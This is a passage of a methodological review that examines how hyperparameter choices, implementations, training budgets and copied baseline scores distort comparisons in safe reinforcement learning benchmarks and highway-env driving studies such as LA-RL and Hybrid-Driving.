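Giving every method the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair, as the same sweep shows. The entropy coefficient sets the size of the agent's bonus for keeping its actions varied, which helps it explore. When Tomilin and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 0.02 on Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 25.3 to 70.1 and FOCOPS's fell from 50.3 to 29.3. With no bonus, PPO-Lagrangian scored 4.7 and FOCOPS 53.5, although FOCOPS then slightly exceeded the cost limit. A researcher could therefore use the same coefficient for both methods, call the comparison controlled, and still give either one a large lead through the choice of coefficient.

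*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, recommends instead that researchers give every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well and report the range of settings they searched for each one, the number of trials, and the measure they used to pick the final settings.

CRAX's two sweeps come fairly close to this. One covered general settings such as the clip, and the other settings specific to each safe method. On Point Push, the two sweeps together tried 12 changes from the default for each of PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, and slightly more for the other two methods. The next table lists the highest return that each method reached at a cost below 25.

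| Method | Best return within the limit | Setting changed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81.2 | Clip lowered to 0.1 | 300 million |
| PPO with the PID multiplier | 75.3 | Clip lowered to 0.2 | 300 million |
| FOCOPS | 71.2 | Penalty on changing the policy cut from 1.5 to 0.5 | 500 million |
| P3O | 34.0 | Initial cost penalty raised from 0.01 to 0.1 | 500 million |

PPO-Lagrangian leads after tuning, and FOCOPS is third despite its longer training. The gaps are smaller than either the default clip or the smallest clip would suggest, because FOCOPS also improved with tuning. It improved with larger policy changes, whereas the PPO-based methods needed smaller ones, so no single definition of a "cautious" update would have suited all four methods.

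These are the best of about a dozen results on three seeds, so they make every method look better than it is. Nobody has tested combinations, such as a small clip with a larger entropy bonus. P3O ranks last in large part because the cutoff is strict, since at a clip of 0.1 it scored 82.1 with a cost of 25.9.

That example also shows why the guide warns against tuning safe methods by reward alone. A search for the highest return on Point Push would pick the P3O policy that breaks the limit. For PPOSauté, the same rule would pick a setting with a cost of 84.5.

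The ordinary learning settings had a larger effect here than the safety settings, although papers that introduce a new constrained method tend to discuss the settings that handle the constraint. Changing the step size of PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier, a safety setting, moved its return on Push between 23.7 and 39.4.

### One name, several programs

Changing the implementation can also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page in the library's documentation, compares TRPO with PPO in the same three libraries as the earlier PPO comparison. These are the average returns on the half-cheetah task without constraints.

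| Library | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | 3,507 | 3,313 |
| Tianshou | 6,299 | 4,256 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 5,075 | 7,185 |

PPO is ahead in two of the libraries and TRPO in the third. The order within each library is uncertain because results vary so much between runs. TRPO's 7,185, for example, has a standard deviation of 3,651. But researchers who added a multiplier to one library's PPO and to another's TRPO could easily mistake a difference like this for a difference in safety method.

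The OmniSafe page compares only unconstrained algorithms with other libraries. For safe methods, the best evidence is still Ji and colleagues' comparison of SafePO with older code, in which changing only the code moved PPO-Lagrangian from one side of the cost limit to the other.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Henderson and colleagues stressed in 2018 that hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), network architectures and implementation details can strongly affect a paper's conclusions. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues attributed a substantial share of the apparent progress in policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, to details of the code. Huang and colleagues catalogued many such details for PPO in 2022.

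Results still depend on the implementation, even when researchers use standard libraries. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) tested five popular versions of PPO in 56 environments. Three beat human performance in half of their trials, while the other two did so in fewer than 15 per cent. Even the three better versions showed statistically significant differences from one another in nine environments. The study was not about safe reinforcement learning, but PPO-Lagrangian and P3O both extend PPO, and their code has had far less scrutiny.

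Recent safety papers take their baselines from several places. *RECREG* (2026) uses OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. *SB-TRPO* uses SafePO's code and sets the cost limit to zero, so its baseline scores aren't directly comparable to those in the many tables that use a limit of 25. *Safety Modulation* (2025) uses what it calls the official implementations of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO and cites a 2019 paper by Berner and colleagues for them. All three papers list these baselines under the same names.

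### Training length and the reuse of data

A short training run can make a baseline look weak. The OmniSafe page gives two different scores for its own PPO on each velocity task. On the humanoid, PPO scored 1,106 in the comparison with other libraries and 9,116 in the main results table, which used 10 million steps. The page doesn't give the number of training steps for the comparison, but it also includes learning curves for 1 million steps, so shorter training is the most likely explanation for the lower score. The difference depends on the robot. The ant's two scores are much closer, at 4,296 and 5,978, and the hopper scored slightly less in the main table.

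The number of steps can also be a misleading measure of how much training a method has had. PPO and most safe methods in this field are on-policy, meaning they learn only from fresh experience. SAC is off-policy and reuses stored steps, so it usually needs fewer steps but more computation per step.

Tomilin and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy methods on four CRAX tasks, training every method for 500 million steps. SAC used each stored step 16 times on average, while PPO made six passes over each batch. Neither type was better overall. SAC-Lagrangian scored 4,988 on Humanoid Height, where PPO-Lagrangian scored 2,719, and it was slightly better on Reach. PPO-Lagrangian did better on Point Goal and Ant Velocity.

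On the two tasks it lost, SAC-Lagrangian finished with costs of only 5.4 and 0.4, far below its limit of 25. Its multiplier may have been too strong. CRAX tuned the on-policy methods in its sweeps but not SAC-Lagrangian, which might have won both tasks with a better setting.

The algorithms also took different amounts of time to train for the same number of steps. In a speed test on Reach, a full run took SAC 41 minutes and PPO 13, so PPO could have trained for about three times as many steps in the same computing time. Comparing methods after equal steps is fairer if the experience will eventually come from a physical robot, but equal computing time may be fairer if all of it comes from a fast simulator. If a paper compares an off-policy method with on-policy baselines after a million steps, its result may not hold when the methods get equal computing time.

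### The same baseline in different papers

The easier Point Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium appears in many papers, so it shows how much a baseline's score can vary between papers that use the same task name. The first two rows of the table below come from runs of 10 million steps with a limit of 25. The second row is from *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), and the third is from *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026), which presents a method for predicting near-term danger before each action.

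| Source | PPO-Lagrangian return | CPO return |
|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | 12.96 | 20.46 |
| Milosevic and colleagues | 9.4 | 20.4 |
| *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating* | 8.14 | −0.12 |

The first two sources almost agree about CPO. *KFCPO* (2025) supports them: CPO had the highest return there too and exceeded the limit with a cost of 28.05, compared with 28.84 in OmniSafe. Results for PPO-Lagrangian vary more. Spoor and colleagues trained it for 35 million steps on Point Goal at the same limit and got a return of 22.8, more than twice Milosevic and colleagues' figure.

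The risk-gating paper is the outlier. Its PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 90.27, three and a half times OmniSafe's 25.80, and its CPO earned no reward. The constraint probably didn't cause these results, because ordinary PPO also did badly in that paper, with a return of 11.37 compared with 25.44 in OmniSafe. Shorter training or a different setup would explain all three results.

Some of its baseline figures also appear to rest on very little data. CPO's cost has a mean of 25.67 and a standard deviation of 36.30, which is exactly what three values of 0, 0 and 77 would give. The means and standard deviations of TRPO-Lagrangian and another baseline, RCPO, match to two decimal places on both of the paper's navigation tasks. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the two rows probably report the same runs or the same code under two names.

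#### What copying a score would do

Researchers can save a lot of computing time by copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the baseline. But the copied score depends on the earlier paper's code, training budget and settings. Suppose a new method earns 15 on Point Goal and stays within the limit. It beats Milosevic and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian score by 60 per cent but falls 34 per cent short of Spoor and colleagues'. Both baseline scores were reported honestly, and an author could cite either.

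Copying published baseline scores can also make a new method look worse than it is. The risk-gating paper ranks methods by reward divided by cost, and its own method comes first on Point Goal with 0.146. OmniSafe's published figures give 0.50 for PPO-Lagrangian, 0.71 for CPO and 0.46 for unconstrained PPO, so the new method would rank below all three. That comparison would be unfair if the new method's agent trained under the same conditions that lowered the rerun baselines' scores.

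Rerunning a baseline is better than copying published numbers, but researchers should still check the rerun against them, which takes no extra training. When a rerun baseline earns less than half of what other groups report, a paper should explain the difference before claiming that its own method is better.

### A rerun with a different learning rate

Few papers rerun their baselines with changed settings, but Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) did so in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PCRPO, is designed for cases where the update that would raise reward would also raise cost. It removes from the reward update and the cost-reducing update the part of each that works against the other, and averages what is left. They compared PCRPO in OmniSafe with PPO-Lagrangian and the projection methods CUP and PCPO, training every method for 10 million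 steps.

In the first comparison, PPO-Lagrangian and CUP had a learning rate of 0.0003, while PCPO and PCRPO had 0.001. The learning rate scales how much the network's weights change at each update. For the rerun, the researchers set it to 0.001 for every baseline, kept it constant instead of gradually reducing it, and changed nothing else. They tested the methods on ant, hopper and swimmer velocity tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and CUP did badly on the ant task. PCRPO beat all three baselines on the hopper task, where the paper reports that only PCRPO stayed safe. The swimmer results were similar. The researchers concluded that their method, PCRPO, was significantly superior.

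The rerun mostly shows that PPO-Lagrangian and CUP perform poorly with a high learning rate. Their initial rate more than tripled, to 0.001. If the original schedule reduced the rate to zero, their average over the whole run rose nearly sevenfold. PCPO already started at 0.001, so only its reduction schedule changed. PCRPO kept its original rate.

The learning rate also affects the two kinds of method differently. PCPO and PCRPO make trust-region updates, so the cap on policy change sets the size of the step, and the learning rate normally affects only the networks that estimate future reward and cost. In PPO-Lagrangian it directly affects the policy as well. Sharing a rate of 0.001 therefore didn't make the test equal, much as sharing an entropy coefficient didn't in CRAX. A higher rate doesn't always hurt PPO-Lagrangian, since doubling it to 0.001 doubled the return on CRAX's Point Push.

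Gu and colleagues anticipated the complaint about tuning. They point out that Ji and colleagues, who built OmniSafe, had already fine-tuned the original settings, which "may represent the best performance achievable" by the baselines. PCRPO also did well against the baselines with those settings, so the paper's claim doesn't depend on the rerun. This is a reasonable defence for the hopper, where the cost limit was 25, as in OmniSafe's benchmark. It is weaker for the ant and the swimmer, whose limits were 0.5 and 3.5, because settings that work at 25 may not work at limits up to 50 times stricter.

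PCRPO had its own safety settings for each task. It optimizes reward and cost together when the cost is within a set margin around the limit. The margin ran from 0.25 below the limit to 0.25 above it for the ant, and from 9 below the limit up to the limit itself for the hopper.

Even the hopper result with the original settings is hard to reconcile with other published numbers. Gu and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian and CUP struggled to stay safe on that task. In the OmniSafe benchmark, with the same task, limit and number of steps, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 13.96 and CUP with 7.48. Both are under the limit of 25, so a reader who had only the benchmark would count both baselines as safe. The difference may come from the choice of seeds, since PPO-Lagrangian's cost had a standard deviation of 19.33, or from a change in the library between versions. "Struggled" may also refer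 to the cost during training.

### Tuning only the new method

A more common imbalance is that researchers try several settings for their own method but only one for each baseline. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new rule for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier. The rule estimates the disturbances that make the cost fluctuate during training and corrects for them. It also replaces the fixed cost limit with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly towards the limit.

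The paper's main argument against PID multipliers is that their performance depends heavily on the gains, the numbers that set the strength of each term. Yet its sensitivity tables compare several settings of the new rule with only one setting of the PID rule. These results are for PPO on a task where a racing car drives to goals. The violation rate is the share of training in which the cost was above the limit.

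| Rule | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier, one setting | 84.4% |
| PID multiplier, one setting | 79.3% |
| New rule, proportional gain 1 | 70.0% |
| New rule, proportional gain 0.1 | 33.1% |
| New rule, proportional gain 0.01 | 20.4% |

Every setting of the new rule beat both baselines, which is why the paper describes it as robust. But the violation rate more than tripled from the best setting to the worst, and the worst was only nine points better than PID. The authors say the PID rule responds just as strongly to its own gains. If so, a similar search over those gains might have closed much of the gap.

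The paper's mathematics is another reason for that search. Zhang and colleagues prove that the PID rule is a special case of theirs. Replacing the moving target with the fixed limit gives their formula the same three terms as PID, with gains that partly adjust themselves during training. They ran a version without the moving target, and its violation rate was 65.4 per cent. That is about 14 points lower than PID's rate, while the full method's rate was about 46 points lower. Better gains could account for the 14 points, but the rest of the improvement seems to depend on the moving target.

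The paper also has good evidence in its favour, since the new rule had a lower violation rate than PID in all eight combinations of four underlying algorithms and two tasks. Some leads were small, such as 71.2 per cent against 73.3 with TD3 on the racing task, and others were large, such as 40.6 against 70.5 with TD3 on a pushing task. An advantage that appears with four algorithms is unlikely to come entirely from one badly tuned baseline. A sweep of the PID gains on the same tasks would show how much of the advantage remains when PID is well tuned.

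### Few direct replications

Direct replications, in which a second group repeats a published safe-RL experiment and reports whether the result holds, seem to be scarce. One query of a preprint archive for work from 2025 onwards returned ten results, none of them a stand-alone replication of a safe-RL paper. The query didn't cover the wider web, the journal *ReScience* or the reproducibility challenges run for machine learning conferences, so it may have missed some.

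Each new paper trains the old methods again, so there are many partial reruns. They suggest that some baseline results are much easier to reproduce than others. On Ant Velocity with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 3,262 after 10 million steps in the OmniSafe benchmark. Spoor and colleagues got 3,387 after 35 million steps, and Tomilin and colleagues, checking CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium, got about 3,000 in both after 2 million. On Point Goal, by contrast, PPO-Lagrangian's published returns range from 8.1 to 22.8.

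Agreement is probably easier on Ant Velocity because the speed limit caps how fast a robot can run without breaking it, so any competent program earns a similar return. Point Goal has no such cap, and returns keep rising with training and tuning as the robot finds better routes between hazards and reaches more goals. Reproducing the published Ant Velocity score therefore rules out serious bugs in a group's PPO-Lagrangian, but it doesn't show that the same code and settings make a strong baseline for navigation.

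## Why results in highway-env rarely line up

Papers on learned driving often use the same simulator for different tasks, whereas the papers that disagree about PPO-Lagrangian's score on Point Goal at least ran a task with the same name. Many driving papers use highway-env, which Edouard Leurent released in 2018. It shows a motorway from above with the cars as small rectangles, leaves out realistic sensors and detailed vehicle physics, and runs on an ordinary PC. Researchers can change nearly every setting, and in most papers they change several.

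### The simulator and its defaults

The agent drives one car on a straight road with other traffic. Once a second it chooses to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Built-in controllers turn that choice into steering and acceleration. The other cars follow fixed rules. The Intelligent Driver Model sets each car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car in front, and MOBIL decides when the car changes lane.

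These are the default settings in the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the simulator's documentation page for this task.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Lanes | 4 |
| Other vehicles | 50 |
| Density | 1 |
| Episode length | 40 seconds |
| Decisions per second | 1 |
| Reward for a collision | −1 |
| Reward for speed | 0 at 20 m/s, rising to 0.4 at 30 m/s |
| Reward for lane position | 0.1 in the right-most lane, falling to 0 in the left-most |
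| Reward for changing lane | 0 |

The simulator adds up the reward terms at each step and rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. Density and the number of vehicles are separate settings. Density controls how tightly the simulator packs the cars, so adding vehicles without raising the density mostly makes the queue of traffic longer.

Another version, highway-fast-v0, runs about 15 times as fast. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) lists the fast version's settings as three lanes, 20 vehicles and 30-second episodes. If a paper says only that it used "highway-env with default settings", readers can't tell which version it used.

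The software version is another unknown. Papers often cite the 2018 release regardless of which version they ran, and the documentation page lists one set of default values with no history of changes. The defaults may have changed between two papers without either one showing it.

### Six recent papers

Six papers from 2025 and 2026 report results for plain DQN or PPO in highway-env, so they should be the easiest to compare. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether small language models can drive or improve a DQN agent's reward. *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation* (Toadere, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, tests trained agents on roads that differ from the training road. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write driving rules as code. *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous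 Driving* (Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives PPO a map of nearby risks and a filter for dangerous manoeuvres. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts a language model inside PPO and adds a safety planner. *SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) replaces DQN's random exploration with a language model's suggestions.

The first table shows how they set up the road and the training.

| Paper | Lanes | Traffic | Episode length | Reward | Training |
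|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvar and colleagues | Standard, fast and merging roads | No changes reported | No changes reported | Simulator's own | 20,000 or 50,000 steps |
| Toadere | 3 | 50 vehicles, density 1 | Not stated | Default | 50,000 steps |
| Zeng and colleagues | 4, 5 and 6 | Density 2, 2.5 and 3 | Not stated | Not stated | 90,000 steps for PPO |
| Tian and colleagues | 3 | 4 to 6 surrounding vehicles | Not stated | Own | Not stated |
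| Shu and colleagues | 3 | Low, medium and high density | 60 seconds | Own for LA-RL, not stated for plain baselines | 40,000 steps |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 | 10 vehicles, including the agent's | 40 seconds | Own | 160,000 episodes |

The second shows how they tested the plain baselines and what they found.

| Paper | Measure | Tests | Training seeds | Baseline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvar and colleagues | Episodes without a collision | 100 per road | 1 | DQN: 89% on the standard road after 50,000 steps |
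| Toadere | Episodes with a collision | 1,000 per seed | 5 | DQN: 20.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Average safe driving time | 20 per setting | Not stated | PPO: 10.9, 8.6 and 5.5 seconds |
| Tian and colleagues | Collisions "per 100 episodes" | Not stated | Not stated | PPO: 0.06, DQN: 0.065 |
| Shu and colleagues | Episodes without a collision or planner failure | 100 per density | Not stated | DQN: 67%, 24% and 7%; PPO: 60%, 12% and 5% |
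| Wu and colleagues | Average episode length and reward | Measured during training | 1 run in the learning curves | DQN: 23.3 seconds late in training |

Only three of the six papers give a clear success rate for DQN. In their easiest traffic, the rates are 89, 80 and 67 per cent, but we can't tell from these figures who trained the best DQN.

The agents also received different information. In Anvar and colleagues' study, DQN's input was four numbers: the car's own speed and the time to a collision in the left, current and right lanes. Zeng and colleagues' PPO received the positions, speeds and headings of up to seven nearby cars. Tian and colleagues' method used images.

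### How much each setting matters

A longer episode gives a car more time to crash. If the risk of a crash is constant, a success rate of s over t seconds becomes

s^(T ÷ t) over T seconds.

Shu and colleagues' DQN succeeded in 67 per cent of 60-second episodes in light traffic. By this formula, the same agent would succeed in about 82 per cent of 30-second episodes. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), which tests planning with a language model, uses episodes of 20 one-second decisions. The DQN would succeed in about 87 per cent of episodes of that length.

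The formula can also convert results from shorter episodes to longer ones. Toadere's DQN avoided a collision in 79.6 per cent of episodes. The thesis doesn't state their length, but they probably lasted the standard 40 seconds, because the average return was above 30, which takes more than 30 steps if each step earns at most 1. Over 60 seconds, 79.6 per cent becomes 71 per cent, close to Shu and colleagues' 67. Most of the gap between the two DQN results could therefore come from the difference in episode length.

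This conversion is less reliable in heavy traffic, where crashes tend to come early. At high density, Shu and colleagues' DQN covered 165 metres on average at 19.5 m/s, so a typical run lasted about eight seconds. Shortening the test from 60 seconds to 30 would not have prevented many of the crashes.

Density has an even larger effect. When Toadere raised it from 1 to 1.5 without retraining, DQN's collision rate rose from 20.4 to 81.4 per cent. The change also reversed the ranking of DQN and one rival, a cautious version of QR-DQN. QR-DQN predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of just the average, and the cautious version judges each action by the worst tenth of that range. It crashed in 5.7 per cent of episodes on the training road but in 84.6 per cent at the higher density, slightly more than DQN.

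Shu and colleagues instead trained a new agent for each density. Their results show how well a method can learn to drive in heavy traffic, while Toadere's show how well an agent handles traffic it wasn't trained on. A result labeled "DQN at high density" would therefore measure something different in each paper.

Papers mention the lowest available speed less often, although it determines whether a car can brake for a queue. The agent could choose speeds from 20 to 40 m/s in Zeng and colleagues' tests, 14 to 30 m/s in Toadere's and 0 to 30 m/s in *Steins;Gate Drive*. Zeng and colleagues warn the language model in its instructions that slowing down sometimes can't prevent a collision because the car has a minimum speed. A car that can stop might easily avoid a crash that is unavoidable for one that can't go slower than 20 m/s.

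Training the baseline for longer can also remove a method's lead. Anvar and colleagues let Qwen3-14B, a language model, drive without any training on the task. On the standard road, it avoided a collision in 87 per cent of episodes, while DQN managed 63 per cent after 20,000 training steps and 89 per cent after 50,000. A comparison with only the shorter run would have shown a 24-point safety gain from using a language model, but after the longer run the two were practically tied. On the fast road, Qwen scored 72 per cent, and DQN overtook it by rising from 64 to 79 per cent with the longer training.

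Longer training also made DQN drive more slowly (about 26.8 m/s instead of 28.3 on the standard road) and change lanes half as often. Part of its improvement therefore came from taking fewer risks, and a success rate alone doesn't show how much progress the car gave up.

### When the measures themselves don't match

Wu and colleagues don't report a success rate, but their average episode lengths put an upper limit on it. An episode ends at a collision or after 40 seconds. Late in training, DQN's episodes averaged 23.3 seconds, so at most 58 per cent of them can have lasted the full time. The best version of SARAD averaged 24.9 seconds, so at most 62 per cent of its episodes can have lasted the full time and at least 38 per cent ended in a crash. The agents were still taking some exploratory actions, so the finished policies may be safer, but Wu and colleagues don't test them separately.

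The rewards in that paper are also hard to interpret. Its formula allows plain DQN at most 0.4 per step, but its results list an average of 0.94 for DQN. The simulator's own rescaled reward would be about 0.93 for a car at full speed in the left-most lane, so the results may use that scale. Another group that implemented the printed formula would get returns less than half as large from identical driving.

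Tian and colleagues report 0.06 collisions per 100 episodes for plain PPO, but the unit is unclear. Taken literally, the figure means one crash in about 1,700 episodes. If 0.06 is the share of episodes that end in a crash, PPO crashed in 6 per cent of them. The second reading seems likelier given how often PPO crashes in the other papers, but the crash rate would be a hundred times lower under the first.

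Newer papers still use different setups. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) replaces the five manoeuvres with continuous steering and acceleration, raises the speed limit and adds vehicles. It reports how often an episode ends early, which also happens if the car leaves the road. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* keeps the fast road but studies models of human driving, using recordings from German motorways. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) modifies the simulator and compares its method with PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian. Those baselines connect it to research on constrained methods, but scores from the modified simulator can't be compared with scores from Safety-Gymnasium.

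### LA-RL's results

Shu and colleagues report some of the largest gains over plain baselines. In LA-RL, SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, takes a written description of the traffic as input and selects whether to change lane left, change lane right or stay in lane. PPO trains the model's last layer, along with small networks that turn its output into a decision and an estimate of future reward. A separate planner computes the steering and acceleration.

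Training lasted 40,000 steps per method at each of three traffic densities on a three-lane road, followed by 100 tests of 60 seconds at each density. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 67% | 24% | 7% |
| DQN with a convolutional network | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 60% | 12% | 5% |
| PPO with attention | 94% | 22% | 2% |
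| SO-DM, a planner that favours speed | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| DRB-FSM, a planner with fixed driving modes | 29% | 10% | 2% |
| LA-RL | 100% | 98% | 84% |

LA-RL's lead at medium and high density is far too large to come from a lucky choice of test episodes. But the paper doesn't report how many training runs each method had, so an unlucky run could still have weakened some of the baselines.

PPO with attention, a network design that learns which nearby cars to focus on, came close to LA-RL at low density through what the paper calls passive car-following. The car averaged 20.0 m/s and changed lane 0.06 times per episode. Its average distance was 1,150 metres and its longest was 1,181, so it did almost the same thing in every run. LA-RL averaged 22.4 m/s, changed lane nearly four times per episode and travelled 172 metres further on average.

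A car that stays in lane at 20 m/s on a quiet simulated road will usually avoid crashes, because it rarely catches up with anything and the rule-driven cars behind it slow down. Anvar and colleagues found the same weakness in the simulator. Gemma3-12B, another untrained language model, was told to aim for about 30 m/s when that was safe. On the fast road it drove at about 20.5 m/s and never changed lane, and it also avoided a collision in 94 per cent of episodes.

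The strategy fails in denser traffic. PPO with attention fell to 22 per cent at medium density and 2 per cent at high density, probably because it kept meeting slower cars and had not learned to go around them. Among the plain learning methods, it ranks first at low density but below both DQN and PPO at high density, so a paper that tested only light traffic would have recommended it.

### Three possible sources of the gain

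LA-RL differs from plain PPO in its language model, its reward and its planner. Its reward is positive for speed, overtaking and changing lane, and negative for collisions and getting too close to other cars. The simulator's default reward for a lane change is zero. Shu and colleagues don't say which reward the plain baselines received in the main comparison.

The planner uses model-predictive control. It predicts the car's motion over ten steps of 0.2 seconds, chooses the best series of controls, applies only the first and then plans again. It also has to satisfy a safety condition called a control barrier function. For the car in front, this starts from the spare distance:

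h = gap − α × speed − r

Here r is a fixed safety distance and α makes the required gap grow with speed. From one step to the next, the planner must keep

next h ≥ (1 − γ) × current h

LA-RL sets γ to 0.8, so a car with 10 metres of spare distance must still have at least 2 metres one step later. This condition lets the car approach another vehicle but forces it to brake before the spare distance runs out. A similar condition covers cars in neighbouring lanes.

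Sometimes no combination of steering and braking can satisfy these conditions. LA-RL therefore includes slack, which lets the planner break a condition but adds a penalty to its calculations. Slack keeps the planner working in tight traffic, but it weakens the "safety guarantees" in the paper's title. LA-RL failed in 16 per cent of high-density tests. Krasowski and colleagues' provably safe agents had no such exception, though they controlled much simpler systems.

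Plain DQN and PPO have no planner of this kind, so the simulator carries out any dangerous manoeuvre they choose. If LA-RL's language model chooses the same manoeuvre, the planner may still prevent the crash. The main comparison therefore tests a learned driver with an emergency system against learned drivers without one.

SO-DM and DRB-FSM have safety planners, but they did worse than plain DQN at every density. Shu and colleagues mainly blame the lack of slack, which can leave the planner without a solution. Their success rate counts that as a failure, just like a crash. So SO-DM's 32 per cent success rate at low density doesn't mean it crashed in the other 68 per cent of tests, and we can't infer much from it about how a planner with slack would affect DQN.

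#### What the ablation tests

Shu and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes. In one, they replaced their reward with the simulator's original. In the other, they lowered the penalty for using slack, which gave the planner more freedom to break its safety conditions. They tested both on harder roads in 30-second episodes.

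In one setting, the success rate was 97.5 per cent with the new reward and 92.5 per cent with the original. Every rate in the ablation is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 episodes per result. The average numbers of lane changes also fit this, and one of them is 2.025, or 81 divided by 40. The table converts the rates into successful episodes out of 40.

| Version | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
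|---|---|---|---|
| Full LA-RL | 39 | 37 | 32 |
| Simulator's original reward | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| Lower penalty for slack | 36 | 35 | 31 |

The difference between 97.5 and 92.5 per cent is two episodes. Across all three settings, the full system succeeded in 108 of 120 episodes and the version with the original reward in 103. The new reward may help a little, but a gap of five episodes could easily be chance, and the two versions did equally well in the densest traffic.

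This result still suggests that the reward isn't the main source of LA-RL's advantage. Even with the simulator's original reward, LA-RL succeeded in 80 per cent of episodes on a five-lane road at density 3. Most of the gain probably comes from the language model, the planner or the two together. The ablation can't separate their effects because every version kept both.

*Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested its components separately. The system combines ChatGPT-3.5 with a set of driving rules that remove unreasonable actions and a graph that estimates the risk of each remaining action. On the four-lane road, the language model alone succeeded in 7.5 per cent of episodes. Adding only the rules raised this to 50 per cent, and adding only the graph raised it to 17.5 per cent. With both, the system succeeded in 80 per cent.

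That makes the planner the more likely source of most of LA-RL's gain, though the evidence is indirect. ChatGPT-3.5 was not trained on the task, while PPO trained part of SmolLM2. Safety filters also don't always help. In Tian and colleagues' results, PPO had a collision figure of 0.06, while PPO-S, apparently the version with only the safety mechanism added, had 0.1. The full system's figure was below 0.04.

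The most useful missing test is plain PPO with LA-RL's planner and reward. If it matched LA-RL's success rate of about 98 per cent at medium density, the language model would be unnecessary for safety, but if it stayed near PPO's 12 per cent, the language model would account for most of the improvement. Testing LA-RL without the planner would also help separate the language model's effect from the planner's.

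The 40,000-step budget could also favour LA-RL, because its language model had already learned from large amounts of text, while the other networks had to learn everything from the simulator. Anvar and colleagues' DQN gained 26 points between 20,000 and 50,000 steps, so Shu and colleagues' DQN might also have improved with more training. But it needed another 74 points to match LA-RL at medium density, which seems a lot to expect from training alone.

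### Which rival scores were copied

Shu and colleagues also compare LA-RL with published methods on a set of harder roads from DiLu, a 2023 system in which a language model drives with the help of stored experiences. These roads are the closest thing highway-env has to a common test for such systems. The comparison also includes Hybrid-Driving and GRAD, a reinforcement learning method that represents traffic as a graph.

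| Setting | GRAD | DiLu | Hybrid-Driving | LA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2 | 69% | 70% | 80% | 97.5% |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 47% | 65% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| 5 lanes, density 3 | 10% | 35% | 45% | 80% |

Shu and colleagues appear to have copied the scores for the three rival methods. They write that they compare the methods' strengths "as highlighted in the respective papers", and their figures match those in Wang and colleagues' paper. Wang and colleagues ran Hybrid-Driving themselves, for 40 episodes per setting, but seem to have taken the GRAD and DiLu scores from earlier work. They write that they couldn't compare the number of safe steps because no such data was public for those two methods, but rerunning the methods would have given them the data. GRAD's scores of 69 and 47 per cent also can't come from 40 episodes, since neither is a multiple of 2.5.

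Wang and colleagues give Hybrid-Driving's score on the densest road as 45 per cent in one chart but 50 per cent in the text. Their stated lead of 10 points over DiLu fits the lower figure, which Shu and colleagues also used.

LA-RL leads Hybrid-Driving by between 17.5 and 35 points, so it would probably still lead in a rerun. The exact size of the lead is less certain, because experiments with the same number of lanes and the same traffic density can still differ in available speeds, random seeds and software version.

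A second comparison, of average driving times, has clearer problems. Shu and colleagues list DiLu at 23.00, 16.00 and 10.10 seconds and ADRD at 25.15, 16.75 and 13.55, the same figures that Zeng and colleagues published. But Zeng and colleagues' hardest road had six lanes. Shu and colleagues label it as a five-lane road and compare the times on it with LA-RL's 24.38 seconds on five lanes. The cars in Zeng and colleagues' tests could also reach 40 m/s, while LA-RL's settings limit them to 30 m/s.

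The DiLu results in the two comparisons can't describe the same performance. At density 2.5, DiLu has a success rate of 65 per cent in one and an average driving time of 16.00 seconds in the other. If 65 per cent of its episodes had lasted the full 30 seconds, the average would have been at least 19.5 seconds. The results probably differ because Zeng and colleagues reran DiLu with a different language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and in their own version of the simulator. The rerun score is much worse than the published one, so LA-RL's lead over DiLu depends on which score is used.

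*PADriver* (2025) tries to make such comparisons fairer by standardizing the test. Its benchmark uses four lanes, 30 vehicles, a density of 2, 30-second episodes and specified random seeds for the traffic. The exact number of seeds is unclear, because the paper describes 30 seeds numbered from 0 to 30, which would be 31.

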